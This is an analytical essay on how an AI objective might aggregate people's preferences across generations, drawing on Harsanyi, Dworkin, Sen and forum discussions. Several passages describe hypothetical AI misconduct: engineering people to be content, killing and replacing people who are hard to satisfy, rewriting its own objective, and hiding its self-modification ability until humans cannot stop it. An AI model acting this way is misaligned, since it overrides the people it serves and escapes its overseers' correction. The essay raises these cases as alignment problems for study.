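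Suppose two versions of R differ only in whether people in 2100 care about having true beliefs. Ann, Ben and Cy would all prefer the version in which people care. But if their utility functions cover only goods and enjoyment, the two versions have the same total utility, which violates the Pareto condition. If the version in which people don't care also gave one person an extra pleasant afternoon, the AI would choose it, against the wishes of all three.

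Narrow functions would also change the choice between the original three histories. If the functions counted only goods and enjoyment, K and R might score equally and E would score highest, because the AI has engineered people in E to be content. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't prevent this. It shows how to combine a given set of functions, and its premises can hold even when those functions leave out most of what people care about.

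The reward models used to train chatbots usually score one response to one prompt, which is a much narrower domain than Arrow's states. Two chatbots could get the same score for every answer even if one gradually led its users to stop checking facts. A rater who dislikes that effect can only mark down individual answers she thinks contribute to it. Developers could have people judge months of use instead of single answers, but that would be slower and more expensive, and a few months would still reveal little about 2100.

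Scoring the state of the whole world would capture some preferences about future values, but not all of them. Shah notes that rewards in reinforcement learning typically depend only on states, whereas the utility functions he considers can depend on history. A state that includes people's values is enough for Ann, because a snapshot of 2100 would show whether today's values had survived. Ben cares whether people's values in 2100 came from a century of open debate or from a night in which the AI altered everyone's mind, and the same snapshot could follow either. His function needs the history, or at least a state that contains a reliable record of it.

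### Preferences that nobody counted has

A preference can also be missing from the sum because none of the people counted has it. The sum then cannot represent the preference, which lies outside the span of their utility functions.

Designers who are unhappy with what the sum favours may add a term of their own. Suppose a designer who worries about value drift gives K a bonus of 0.3, so that it beats R by 2.2 to 2.1. In this example, the bonus has the same effect as raising Ann's weight to about 1.38 and lowering Ben's to about 0.81. Ann already cares about keeping today's values, so the designer has only changed how much her view counts.

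Suppose instead that the designer wants later people to care about the suffering of wild animals, but Ann, Ben and Cy are all indifferent to whether later people care. Then no choice of weights can give the AI this preference. If the designer adds a bonus of 0.1 for it anyway, a version of R worth 2.10 in which people care about wild animals will score 2.20, and the AI will prefer it to a version worth 2.13 in which they don't. If the extra 0.03 is 0.01 for each of the three, then they all prefer the second version and the AI has overruled them.

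In *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, Mennen accepts that an AI can harmlessly have a preference where people have none, if the preference is too slight to affect the AI's utility function. For example, the AI could use its designer's concern for wild animals to choose between histories that the sum ranks exactly equal. But two enormous histories will almost never tie exactly, so allowing such preferences makes very little difference in practice.

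A better reply is that people's preferences can cover questions they have never thought about. Perhaps Ben wants later people to have whatever values they would reach by thinking carefully. If careful thought leads to concern for wild animals, his utility function already assigns higher utility to histories in which later people have that concern, even though he has never considered it. The designer could also be one of the people counted, and his wish would then have the same weight in the sum as anyone else's. But if none of the people counted has the specific preference or a broader one that implies it, the designer can include it without breaking Harsanyi's premises only by counting different people.

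### People who care about each other's satisfaction

An uncle who hopes his niece gets whatever she wants cares about how high her utility is. If she feels the same way about him, each person's utility depends on the other's, so it is less obvious that there are two definite functions to add.

Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Affective interdependence and welfare*, analyse this kind of mutual concern. In their simplest case,

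u₁ = x₁ + a·u₂

u₂ = x₂ + b·u₁

where x₁ and x₂ are how well the uncle and the niece are doing apart from their concern for each other. The number a is how much he cares about her utility, and b is how much she cares about his. Negative numbers mean ill will. Substituting the second equation into the first gives u₁ = x₁ + a·x₂ + ab·u₁, and therefore

u₁ = (x₁ + a·x₂) / (1 − ab)

u₂ = (x₂ + b·x₁) / (1 − ab)

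There is no longer a loop, because each function now depends only on x₁ and x₂, which are facts about the history. The AI can add the two functions as usual.

The solution makes sense only if ab is below 1. Suppose x₁ is 3 and x₂ is 0. If a and b are both 0.5, the uncle's utility is 4 and the niece's is 2, so his good fortune benefits them both. If a and b are both 2, the formulas give −1 for him and −2 for her. These numbers satisfy the equations, but they imply that when two people care about each other this much, good fortune for one makes both worse off. If ab is exactly 1, the formulas divide by zero, and the equations have no solution for most values of x₁ and x₂.

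Suppose instead that a is 2 and b is −2, so that he adores her and she detests him. Then ab is −4, and the formulas give definite but unstable answers. If the uncle slightly misjudges his own utility, she responds to the mistake, he responds to her response, and the error becomes four times as large with each full round. For these repeated corrections to converge, ab must also be above −1.

Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, examined when a population's interdependent utilities yield a unique set of ordinary ones. His analysis uses matrices with a *dominant diagonal*, which here means that, after suitable rescaling, each person's utility changes by less than 1 when everyone else's rises by 1. He extended the theory to infinitely many people so that it could cover an endless line of generations who care about one another.

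Suppose every generation puts a weight of 0.3 on its parents' utility and 0.6 on its children's. If each generation has the same x, the equation u = x + 0.3u + 0.6u gives u = 10x. With weights of 0.5 and 0.6, the solution is u = −10x, which is absurd in the same way as before. The equations make sense only if generations don't care too strongly about each other's satisfaction, but they put no limit on how strongly generations can care about each other's health or honesty.

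We can also calculate how much later people count when each generation cares only about the next. With a weight of 0.5, the present generation's utility is

u₀ = x₀ + 0.5x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.125x₃ + 0.0625x₄ + …

People born four generations from now, roughly a century away, count for a sixteenth as much as people alive today, even if nobody alive has thought about them. Heifetz and colleagues note that if one person cares about a second, who cares about a third, the first person's solved function includes the third, even if she doesn't know the third exists. They take this as a reason to doubt that the solved functions describe how people think. But it seems to be the right result for an AI that has to trace the effects of its actions on everyone people care about.

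Mutual concern does affect whose interests count for most. Adding the two solved functions with equal weights gives

u₁ + u₂ = [(1 + b)·x₁ + (1 + a)·x₂] / (1 − ab)

If the niece gives her uncle's utility a weight b of 0.5 and he gives hers none, his fortunes count one and a half times as much as hers in the total. Her kindness in effect reduces her own share. If she hated him enough for b to be −1, his fortunes would drop out of the total.

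An AI must also apply people's concern for one another to costs as well as benefits. In *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, Bergstrom (2004) imagines Alice and Bob deciding whether to pay an extra $250 a month for a larger apartment with a study that only Alice would use and a lounge that only Bob would use. Each would pay $100 for their own room and another $50 for the other to have theirs. The total is $300, which suggests that they should move. But if they split the extra rent, each pays $125 for a room worth $100 to them and loses $25. Since each wants the other to be happy, the other's loss makes the move even less attractive. The $300 total is misleading because it includes the pleasure each takes in the other's room but omits the regret each feels about what the other pays.

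### Preferences about the AI's own objective

A world-history also includes what the AI is trying to do, and people may care about this for its own sake. Ben might think that nobody can revise their values freely while a machine weighs every change against the wishes of people from 2026. Ann might find it reassuring to live under an AI whose objective hasn't changed since her parents were young.

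An AI's objective also affects what happens. In Goldstein's main example, an AI that has made 500 paperclips can keep its goal and make 500 more, or adopt a new goal and make 500 staples. A designer comparing two objectives therefore has to compare the whole histories they would lead to, including which objective the AI adopted.

If people care only about results, the sum passes this test. We can score each candidate objective by the total utility of the history it produces. An AI that maximises the sum picks the available history with the highest total, so no other objective can score better. This assumes that the AI would have the same options under every candidate objective and that people's utilities stay on the same scale.

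Most voting rules cannot do this. Koray (2000), in *Self-selective social choice functions verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorems*, asked which rules would choose themselves if a society used them to choose its voting rule. Among rules that treat all options alike and always pick an option if everyone ranks it first, he found that only dictatorships always choose themselves. The mathematician Arkadii Slinko says that a rule that fails to choose itself "rejects itself according to its own rationale".

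Easier tests don't help much. Hermida-Rivera and Kerman (2025), in *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules*, show that for rules that treat all options alike, facing one rival at a time is just as demanding as facing several at once. Barberà and Jackson, in *Choosing How to Choose*, consider a society that votes on how large a majority to require for any change. They find that in some situations, whatever majority the society required, it would vote to replace that requirement under the requirement itself. The sum avoids these difficulties because it uses the strength of people's preferences on a common scale, whereas Koray's rules use only rankings.

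The sum can fail the test when people care about the objective itself. Suppose Ben takes 0.3 off his score for any history in which an AI maximises the sum. The best outcome such an AI can achieve is then R, whose total falls from 2.1 to 1.8. A more modest AI might prevent E and otherwise leave people alone, which leads to R with a probability of 70 per cent and K with a probability of 30 per cent. If Ben has no complaint about this AI, its expected total is 0.7 × 2.1 + 0.3 × 1.9 = 2.04. This is higher than 1.8, so a designer who wants the highest expected sum should build the modest AI instead of one that maximises the sum.

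This isn't a contradiction, because a designer can use the sum to compare objectives without making it the objective that the AI pursues. Harsanyi's theorem is about how to rank outcomes, and what the AI maximises is part of the outcome, so even someone who fully accepts the theorem can't infer that the AI should maximise the sum.

The problem is harder when people's preferences change in response to the AI's objective. One participant in the discussion of Mennen's post imagined someone altering himself in advance so that he would become a utility monster if and only if the AI's rule rewarded utility monsters. The designer would then need to know people's preferences to choose the rule, but those preferences would depend on the rule. Mennen's cap on the range of everyone's utility function would limit how much anyone could gain, but people could still adjust their preferences within it. Recording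 everyone's preferences before announcing the rule would also help, though people might guess the rule.

### Why later people would still have no say

Goldstein's paperclip example also shows the difference between representing a future utility function and using it to evaluate outcomes. The AI's present function gives 1 point per paperclip, and the new one would give 10 per staple. If the AI judges by its present function alone, keeping its goal is worth 1,000 points and switching is worth 500, so it keeps its goal. The new function affects this calculation only because adopting it would reduce the number of paperclips.

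Goldstein compares this with a proposal by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in which an agent averages the scores of its present and future functions. The present function gives switching 500 points and the future one gives it 5,000, for an average of 2,750. Both functions give 1,000 to keeping the old goal, because in that case they are the same. The AI now switches, because the future function's high score raises the average for switching above 1,000.

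A sum of the utility functions of people alive today treats later people's values in the first of these ways. Those values are part of w, but none of the u's belongs to a later person. In the thread on *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, wedrifid said "Lucky them" of future people who benefit from the altruism of people alive now. Another participant wanted this arrangement, saying that other people should get only the weight his own utility function gave them.

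How well later people fare depends on exactly what today's people want for them. Suppose the AI brings about R, and after decades of free debate almost everyone in 2100 wants to leave the Moon as it is. Settling the Moon would add 0.5 to the total of the utility functions recorded in 2026, and letting later people have their way would add only 0.2, so the AI settles it. Ben wanted people to be free to revise their values, and the AI has left them free to do so, but his wish did not require the AI to act on their revised values.

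Arrow described an older view of society that has the same consequence. He took it for granted that society's ranking of two options will change when its members' values change. He argued that denying this means assuming, as Plato's followers did, that there is a social good independent of what anyone wants. If an AI maximises a sum fixed in 2026, its ranking will be as independent of what people in 2100 want as Plato's would be, even though its objective comes from people's wishes and doesn't presuppose an independent good.

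Today's people could prevent this if enough of them wanted to. If letting later people decide had been worth 0.6 in total, the AI would have left the Moon alone. People could also want later generations to have full control over the AI, including the power to replace its objective, and the sum would represent that preference too. But later generations would then have control because people in 2026 wanted them to have it, and those people could have wanted something else.

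## Should preferences about other people's values count?

If people in 2100 will have only as much say as people in 2026 want them to have, their say depends on whether the AI counts what people in 2026 want for others. Some critics of adding up preferences think it should not. They object that counting wishes about other people's lives gives some people more than their share of weight in the total, much as the niece's kindness did for her uncle.

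### An egoist and an altruist

Mennen gave a small example of the problem in the thread under his 2013 post. Let h₁ and h₂ measure how well two people's own lives are going. The first person is an egoist, so u₁ = h₁. The second is an altruist who cares about both lives equally, so u₂ = (h₁ + h₂)/2. Then

u₁ + u₂ = 1.5h₁ + 0.5h₂

and the egoist's good has three times the weight of the altruist's. Suppose the AI has one dose of a medicine that would raise h₁ by 1 or h₂ by 2. The altruist needs it more, and she would rather have it herself, since that is worth 1 to her and the egoist's having it is worth only 0.5. The AI gives it to the egoist anyway, because the total is then 1.5 instead of 1.

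Another participant added a person who wants the egoist to do badly:

| The second person | Her utility function | Sum with the egoist's |
|---|---|---|
| Egoist | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ |
| Altruist | (h₁ + h₂)/2 | 1.5h₁ + 0.5h₂ |
| Spiteful | (h₂ − h₁)/2 | 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂ |

When she is spiteful, her own good gets the same weight as the egoist's, which it did not when she was kind. The result is much worse with more people like her. If the egoist lived among three of them, his good would have a weight of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the AI would harm him even when this made nobody else's life better.

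### Personal and external preferences

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the general objection in *The DeFunis Case*, an essay in The New York Review of Books of 5 February 1976. The essay compares two men whom American law schools rejected. The University of Texas rejected Sweatt in 1945 because he was black. The University of Washington rejected DeFunis in 1970, although it would have admitted him with the same record if he had belonged to one of several minorities. Most people in Texas just after the war probably preferred segregation, so a policy of satisfying as many preferences as possible seemed to justify rejecting Sweatt. Dworkin thought it was a mistake to count all of those preferences.

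Dworkin called a preference *personal* if it is for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, and *external* if it is about which goods and opportunities other people get. A white applicant might have a personal preference for segregation because it improves his chances of admission, and an external one because he despises black people. If officials count the external preference, a black applicant's prospects depend on what others think of him as well as on how many people want the same place. Dworkin argued that this destroys the equal treatment that made adding up preferences attractive.

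Kind preferences have a similar effect. Suppose a town can afford either a swimming pool or a theatre, and that 40 people would use the pool, 50 would use the theatre, and 20 would use neither but admire athletes. The theatre wins 50 to 40 on personal preferences, but the pool wins 60 to 50 if the admirers count. Dworkin called this a form of double counting, because swimmers benefit from other people's preferences as well as their own. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1999) took the same view of concern for others in *Utility, Informed Preference, or Happiness*, and wanted social decisions to leave it out.

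A preference about what someone else will value is external on any natural reading of Dworkin's distinction, while a preference about one's own later values, such as a former addict's hope never to want heroin again, is personal. The boundary isn't always clear. A white student may say he simply likes having white classmates, which sounds personal, but he might not feel that way if he didn't look down on students of other races. Dworkin thought no practical test could separate the personal and external parts of such a preference. He concluded that where prejudice against a minority is widespread, total preference satisfaction can't fairly justify putting that minority at a disadvantage.

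"Double counting" is a misleading name for the problem. Each of the 20 admirers has one utility function, which enters the sum once. The swimmers do well because more people care about their swimming. H.L.A. Hart, another legal philosopher, objected that leaving the admirers out would be undercounting. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, agrees that including them looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided that external preferences shouldn't count. Dworkin later said that he meant the phrase as a summary of his argument, not as the argument itself.

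Dworkin's deeper argument is that people who add up preferences do so because they think everyone matters equally, so they can't be neutral about a Nazi's wish that Jews should have less because they are Jews. Chang thinks it is an exaggeration to call counting such a wish a contradiction, since a utilitarian can believe that a political theory is false and still count the wishes of those who hold it. But that utilitarian may then have to sacrifice some people's own interests because a theory he rejects is popular. Dworkin's argument would also exclude wishes based on any moral theory other than utilitarianism, including egalitarian ones, which may be more than he wanted.

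### Laundering preferences

Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, starts from the complaint that a total of utilities cannot distinguish between feeding a starving person and indulging his sadism. The usual remedy is to keep the total and give people rights that protect them from the sadist. Goodin thinks we should first try to launder the preferences, by looking at why people want what they want and filtering out the objectionable part before adding.

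Harsanyi wanted to exclude preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that our duty to satisfy other people's preferences comes from a general goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another. A malicious person's other preferences would still count. Harsanyi originally included altruistic preferences, but Chang reports that by 1988 he had come to agree with Dworkin that these should be excluded too.

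A milder option would be to give hatred less weight, but this only raises the number of haters needed to make someone's weight negative. If the spiteful people in Mennen's thread had their dislike of the egoist counted at a tenth of its strength, it would take 21 of them instead of three. The philosopher R.M. Hare defended counting every preference, arguing that no actual Nazis hated intensely enough to outweigh their victims' suffering. Chang replies that hatred of any intensity can outweigh the victims' suffering if there are enough persecutors per victim. This seems decisive against Hare, and an aggregate of eight billion people could include minorities small enough for such a ratio to be realistic.

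### The prude and the lewd

Any filter of this kind can conflict with unanimity. Amartya Sen showed this in 1970 with what is now called the *liberal paradox*. In his example, two men could read a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would rather not read it, but would mind even more if the other man enjoyed it. The other man, whom Sen calls lewd, would like to read it, but would take even more pleasure in the thought of the prude reading it and being uncomfortable.

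| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose each person has a right to decide what he himself reads. Then the lewd man reading the book is better than nobody reading it, because he wants to read it. Nobody reading it is better than the prude reading it, because the prude doesn't want to. But both men prefer the prude reading it to the lewd man reading it, so by the Pareto condition that is better too. These three judgements form a cycle, so no option is best.

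Laundering, which counts only people's preferences about their own lives, removes the cycle in Sen's example but overrides a unanimous preference. The lewd man gets the book, although both men would rather the prude had it. Adding up their full utility functions with positive weights respects unanimous preferences but overrides one man's choice about his own reading. Sen concluded that we should sometimes set aside the Pareto condition, which ranks one option above another whenever everyone prefers it.

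The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed instead that people should be able to trade their rights away. The prude could agree to read the book in return for the lewd man's promise not to. Sen replied that nobody could make sure the prude actually read it, and that either man might refuse the bargain because he believes in minding his own business. Chang answers that a man who refuses on principle doesn't prefer the trade, all things considered, so nobody has overridden a unanimous preference.

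Gibbard's solution, which lets people waive their rights, is convincing when two adults are deciding who reads a novel. It doesn't work for the values of people in 2100, who can't agree to give up a right to form their own values because they don't exist yet.

### What else the filter removes

A filter that excludes every external preference would also remove most of what today's people want for the future. Ann, Ben and Cy's wishes about later people's values are all external, and if those wishes were excluded, a trivial difference in cost could determine which of the three futures is chosen.

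Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), gives a good reason not to reduce parents' hopes for their children to the personal pleasure they get from the children's success. He argues that parents who make sacrifices for their children do so mainly for the children's happiness, with their own pleasure secondary, and that people want actual results even when an illusion would feel exactly the same. An AI that counted only the parents' pleasure could satisfy them with false reports of their children's success.

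Michael Winger, a reader of Dworkin's essay, raised a similar difficulty when he wrote that every argument for charity depends on external preferences. Dworkin replied in The New York Review of Books of 15 July 1976 that he had nothing against people holding external preferences, and that nobody could be a liberal without some. He argued that a policy should not rest on the popularity of such preferences, "good or bad". A welfare programme can be justified by the personal preferences of the people it helps, or by the argument that it is fair, and neither justification depends on whether the majority likes the programme.

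This is a good answer for the poor of 1976, whose own preferences were part of the calculation. It is much weaker for people in 2100 if the AI's objective includes only the preferences of people alive today. Wedrifid defended such an objective on the grounds that living people care about those who come later, but a filter on external preferences would discard that concern. Later people would then depend entirely on whatever moral principles the designer added.

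The filter can also hurt people alive now. Suppose a mother's utility is 0.4 times her own good plus 0.6 times her son's, and her son cares only about himself. Moving to another city would lower her own good by 1.2 and raise his by 1. Both want to move, since her utility would rise by 0.12 (−0.48 + 0.6) and his by 1. An AI that counted only their personal preferences would find a net loss of 0.2 and stop them.

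Whether this violates the Pareto condition depends on how we state the condition. *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* bases the theorem on which outcomes are *better for* each person. If the move is worse for the mother, stopping it doesn't go against unanimity in this sense. But the paper lets readers choose what "better for" means, and one option is what the person would prefer if she were well informed. Her wish for her son might then count as part of her own good. So we have to decide what belongs to a person's good before we can apply the theorem, and most of the original dispute is about that decision.

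Chang wants the Pareto condition to cover external preferences too. He would follow people's full preferences when they are unanimous, and apply principles of fairness only when they conflict. He admits that this breaks some conditions theorists usually impose on social rankings. An AI that maximises expected utility generally can't do this, because by Harsanyi's theorem its objective would have to be a weighted sum of people's full utility functions, and a filtered objective usually isn't one.

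### Changing the weights instead

Mennen's own suggestion was to keep every preference and give the altruist more weight. With weights a₁ and a₂, the sum becomes

(a₁ + a₂/2)h₁ + (a₂/2)h₂

Doubling the altruist's weight reduces the egoist's advantage from 3:1 to 2:1. Making their lives count equally requires a₁ = 0, which removes the egoist's utility function from the aggregate. Mennen thought this was defensible. The result is fair to the egoist, but only because the altruist happens to care about him as much as herself.

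The correction goes too far in this case because the mother cares more about her son than about herself. If her preferences have a weight of 1, his must have a weight of −0.2 for their lives to count equally. The AI would then score the move at −0.2 × 1 + 0.12 = −0.08 and stop it even though they both want it, as it would if it excluded her external preferences. So with either method, giving equal weight to everyone's own good can be incompatible with respecting what everyone wants.

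Smaller corrections avoid negative weights, but somebody has to decide how large they should be. They also apply to everything a person wants. Halving the weight given to a man who hates his neighbours also halves the weight of his wish for a hospital. The participant who invented the spiteful person thought that people who resist weighted sums mostly worry about how the weights are chosen.

### Two majorities

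Suppose 70 people out of 100 want everybody's descendants to share their religion. Each of them values this at 0.3, and each of the other 30 would lose 0.5 from it. The total gain is 21 and the total loss is 15, so an AI that maximises the plain sum will make the religion universal. Now suppose 70 people want nobody's descendants to be indoctrinated, while the other 30 want their own descendants raised in a strict faith without exposure to any other. With the same numbers, the AI will prevent the strict upbringing. The calculation is the same in both cases, but many people would be appalled by the first result and welcome the second.

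Dworkin's rule excludes both majorities' wishes, since both are external preferences. A designer could still have the AI prevent indoctrination because it is wrong, but that would be a moral judgement about the case, which Dworkin would have been happy to make openly.

Harsanyi's narrower filter excludes malice, but people who want to spread their religion often do so out of love, and may believe it is the best thing anyone could have. Some opponents of indoctrination, meanwhile, may despise believers. Because the filter judges preferences by their motive, it could keep more of the first majority's preferences than the second's. A different filter, which Chang attributes to the legal scholar C. Edwin Baker, excludes only preferences that deny people's equal worth. This doesn't help either, since someone can want to convert the whole world because he thinks every soul matters equally.

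The Pareto condition doesn't apply, since neither majority is unanimous. Giving each member of the minority more than 1.4 times the weight of each member of the majority would reverse either result. But a designer who sets the weights without looking at what people want will reverse both results or neither.

Rights of the kind in Sen's example separate the two cases better. If a person's religion is her own business, the first majority interferes with later people, while the second protects them. But many parents think a child's upbringing is the parents' business, and on that view both majorities interfere. The rule separates the cases only after someone has decided whether the right belongs to the parent or the child.

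A more promising rule would count preferences about *how* later people come to their values and ignore preferences about *which* values they hold. It would exclude the first majority's preference and keep the second's. But it would also exclude a mother's hope that her son will value honesty, and the common hope that people in 2100 won't enjoy cruelty. The rule also needs a definition of indoctrination, and people disagree about whether that includes daily prayers at the age of five or a school that teaches that every religion is equally doubtful. The preference for open procedures over particular beliefs is a liberal value, which the first majority doesn't share. None of these rules distinguishes between the two majorities without a moral judgement, so a designer who wants the AI to treat them differently has to make that judgement and defend it.

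## Whose utility functions are counted, and as of what date?

In the example of the three futures, only Ann, Ben and Cy counted. A real designer has to decide about children born next year, the people of 2100 and the dead. The designer also has to pick a date, because people's preferences change. *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* compares three rules:

- U(w) adds up the scores that w gets from everyone who ever exists in w.
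- U′(w) adds up the scores from everyone alive when the AI makes its decision.
- U″(w) adds up the scores from everyone alive at one fixed date, T₀, whenever the AI makes its decision.

The sum for Ann, Ben and Cy followed U″, with T₀ in 2026.

### Everyone who ever exists

U looks like the fairest of the three because it doesn't exclude anyone for being born late. Dai objects that an AI following it might kill everyone alive and replace them with people who are easier to satisfy. The dead would still count, because they existed, but enough satisfied replacements would outweigh them. The AI might also persuade the living to like the world as it is.

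For example, suppose we add ten later people to each of the three futures, and they are satisfied to degree 0.6 in K, 0.7 in R, and 1.0 in E, where the AI has engineered them to be content.

| History | Ann, Ben and Cy | Ten later people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| K (keep) | 1.9 | 6.0 | 7.9 |
| R (revise) | 2.1 | 7.0 | 9.1 |
| E (engineer) | 1.0 | 10.0 | **11.0** |

E came last by a wide margin when only three people counted, but it wins when later people count too. Four later people would have been enough, because E gains 0.3 on R with each one and R originally led by 1.1. Taking the average instead of the total gives the same ranking, since all three histories contain thirteen people.

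Giving each later person less weight helps only if that weight shrinks as the number of later people grows. If each living person has a weight of 1, R stays ahead of E as long as the weights of all later people add up to less than about 3.67. That allows about 0.37 each for ten later people and almost nothing each for ten billion.

The score of 1.0 is also suspicious. Someone who is equally content with anything has a utility function that gives every history the same number, and her preferences don't determine whether that number is 1, 0 or −5. The choice doesn't matter when the population is fixed. But if the AI decides whether she will exist, her number counts only in the histories that contain her, so the choice can change which history scores highest.

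If everybody's scale runs from 0 to 1, an extra person can never lower the total, so the AI has a reason to create as many satisfied people as it can. If later people's scales run from −1 to 0 instead, which describes the same preferences, an extra person can never raise the total. A history that pleased Ann, Ben and Cy as much as R does, but in which nobody else was ever born, would then score 2.1 and beat all three futures in the table. A designer could put the zero at the point where a life is just worth living, but that is a judgement about welfare, and people's choices between gambles don't reveal it.

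### Everyone alive at the time of each decision

An AI that follows U′ has no such reason to create contented people, because they don't yet exist when it decides whether to create them. The problem with U′ is that the AI's objective changes as people are born and die.

In the Moon example, the utility functions of 2026 favour settlement by 0.3, but the people of 2100 want to leave the Moon as it is. Under U′, the AI plans in 2026 to settle it. In 2100, the AI counts the people alive then and drops the plan, which is time-inconsistent because it has learned nothing new.

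A capable AI would predict in 2026 that its later self will abandon the plan, which is a loss of 0.3 by the utility functions it is using now. Dai argues that it will therefore rewrite its objective at the first opportunity so that it always uses the utility functions of the people of 2026. U′ then becomes U″, with T₀ set at the moment the AI first managed to rewrite itself, and the AI serves only one generation even though the designer wanted each to count in its turn.

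A commenter replied that only a badly programmed AI would freeze its objective. Suppose the objective scores what happens in 2026 by the wishes of people in 2026, and what happens in 2100 by the wishes of people in 2100. Freezing would replace this function with a different one. An AI that judges the change by the original function will find that it lowers the score for 2100, so it won't make the change. On this view, Dai's argument relies on the phrase "current utility function", which is ambiguous when the function depends on time.

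This is correct, but it reintroduces the problem with U. If the AI in 2026 already cares how satisfied the people of 2100 will be by their own standards, it can raise its score by ensuring that the people alive in 2100 are easy to satisfy. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, raise a similar worry about any AI that serves a group for a long time. A group with less varied preferences might be easier to satisfy, and an AI could create such a group by changing people's minds or influencing which groups grow.

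*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) works through a case in which an agent's preferences are inconsistent because of how it values delay. The agent divides the value of anything t days away by 1 + t. On Monday it prefers 30 units on Wednesday, worth 10 to it, to 16 units on Tuesday, worth 8. On Tuesday it prefers the 16 units, because the 30 are now worth only 15. An AI like this has a reason on Monday to rewrite its formula so that it always counts the days from Monday.

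They also list reasons why an AI might not rewrite itself. Its designers may have made that impossible, or it may dislike being altered. It may be too busy, or may be hiding the ability until humans can no longer stop it. Relativity could leave it without a single clock to measure time by. Or it may control its later self in other ways, such as by giving that self less intelligence or information.

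The last possibility matters most for U′ because it means locking the objective isn't enough. An AI that couldn't change its objective could still launch machines in 2026 that will settle the Moon regardless of what anyone wants in 2100. To prevent this, designers would have to stop the AI from making any commitment it can't later undo, and most large projects are commitments of this kind.

U′ also needs a definition of "alive". One participant in the thread imagined an AI that freezes a dying patient so that doctors can revive her later. While frozen, she has no working mind and so arguably no current preferences, and the AI could then ignore her. A sensible designer would still count the preferences she had before, but this moves away from U′ towards a rule that counts people as of an earlier date.

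### Everyone alive at one fixed date

U″ gives the AI a stable objective and no reason to create people just to have their preferences counted. The drawback is that people born after T₀ count only as much as earlier people care about them. Wedrifid relied on the altruism of living people to protect them. Another participant went further, arguing that people already care about everything worth considering. He thought adding anything else would be as arbitrary as adding the utility function of a random AI that wants paperclips.

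If that argument justifies leaving out people who aren't yet born, it seems to justify leaving out living people too. Someone in the thread asked why the AI should count anybody except its builders, who may also care about other people. The builders' altruism could cover everyone else alive in 2026, just as the altruism of people alive in 2026 is supposed to cover people in 2100. Most people would not accept that arrangement for themselves, however kind the builders were. Anyone who defends U″ therefore needs a reason for excluding the unborn that doesn't also justify excluding everyone but the builders.

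*Current-population utilitarianism* is a version of U″ that offers such a reason. It adds up the preferences of the people alive in the last years before a very powerful AI exists, and never updates the total. The reason is political. Only those people can help or obstruct the project, so the builders have to make concessions only to them. Its answer to the objection that the AI will treat later people badly, or that culture will stagnate, is that the sum already reflects these worries to the extent that living people share them.

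Like future people, many people alive today, including most of the world's poor, have no power to obstruct an AI project. Current-population utilitarianism still counts them, on the grounds that the project would lose its public support if it published a list of counted people that left out the poor, and that including them takes little away from everyone else because living humans have broadly similar values. It excludes later people on the grounds that their number and values are unknown and they might claim most of the future. One suggested compromise is to count later people explicitly, with a weight that falls quickly with time, so that children and grandchildren matter but remote descendants hardly do.

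This is a realistic account of what builders might agree to, but a weak justification. It explains why nobody will force the builders to count people in 2100, but gives those people no reason to accept the result. It also depends on a guess about public opinion. If voters insisted that the AI count their descendants directly, the same argument would require the builders to do so.

An economic model suggests that an objective that counts only present people may protect their descendants poorly, even if present people care about them. In *Inequality and Social Discounting*, Farhi and Werning (2007) study families whose generations care about one another and whose needs vary in ways that a planner cannot observe. If the planner's objective depends only on the first generation, the efficient policy makes inequality grow without limit while everyone's consumption falls towards zero. Roughly, the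 planner lets people who claim an urgent need consume more now, but gives their descendants less in order to discourage false claims. These reductions accumulate because the objective gives the descendants no separate weight. The model isn't a forecast, since an AI that could tell what each person really needed would not have to use such a policy.

### Incentives before the cut-off date

A fixed date also affects what people do before it arrives. In the thread under *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, Mennen's default was to count everyone alive at the singularity, when AI overtakes human abilities and begins to transform the world. He acknowledged the questioner's earlier point that this would give people a reason to create more people with values like their own. Another commenter added that it would also give them a reason to kill people with different values,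 which Mennen called "a pretty good nail in the coffin".

The questioner had another worry about that date. If a disaster killed most of humanity and the few survivors were brutal, the AI would faithfully carry out their wishes.

Mennen then suggested counting everyone alive on the day of the discussion, or everyone alive at any time in an interval around it, perhaps lasting until the singularity. These rules remove some of the incentives and leave others:

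| Who counts | Having like-minded children | Killing opponents | Changing people's minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive when the AI starts | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Everyone alive at any time in an interval ending when the AI starts | Pays | Doesn't pay | Pays, if the AI uses people's latest preferences |
| Everyone alive on a past date | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay | Pays, unless the AI can recover the preferences of that date |

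A past date does best, but it excludes everyone born since. If the AI had started in 2026 with a list from January 2013, when this discussion took place, no child under 13 would have counted. The last column is also harder to deal with than the others. Registers record who was alive in 2013, but nobody recorded their utility functions, so the AI would have to infer the 2013 functions from what people say and do now, after others have spent years trying to influence them.

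One participant thought the problem was less serious than it sounded, because the same incentives exist in a democracy. A party could gain an advantage by having more children or by killing its opponents' supporters, but killing does not currently look like a good way to win control of the United States. He admitted that with an AI the killing might take a different form, such as one country launching a nuclear attack on another just before the singularity. That difference seems important, because a party that loses an election can try again in a few years, and courts and police would still punish murder. If an AI's sum of preferences fixed the future permanently, people could gain much more by cheating, and there might be nobody left to punish them afterwards.

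Another proposal was for the AI to give less weight to the preferences of anyone who had tried to gain influence by killing people or having children. The participant who proposed it called it a dumb solution, because he didn't know how to define the sense of justice it needs. Penalizing the killers seems workable, since courts already judge motives for murder. Deciding which parents had children to influence an AI would be much harder, and a religious couple with eight children might come under suspicion for living as their grandparents did.

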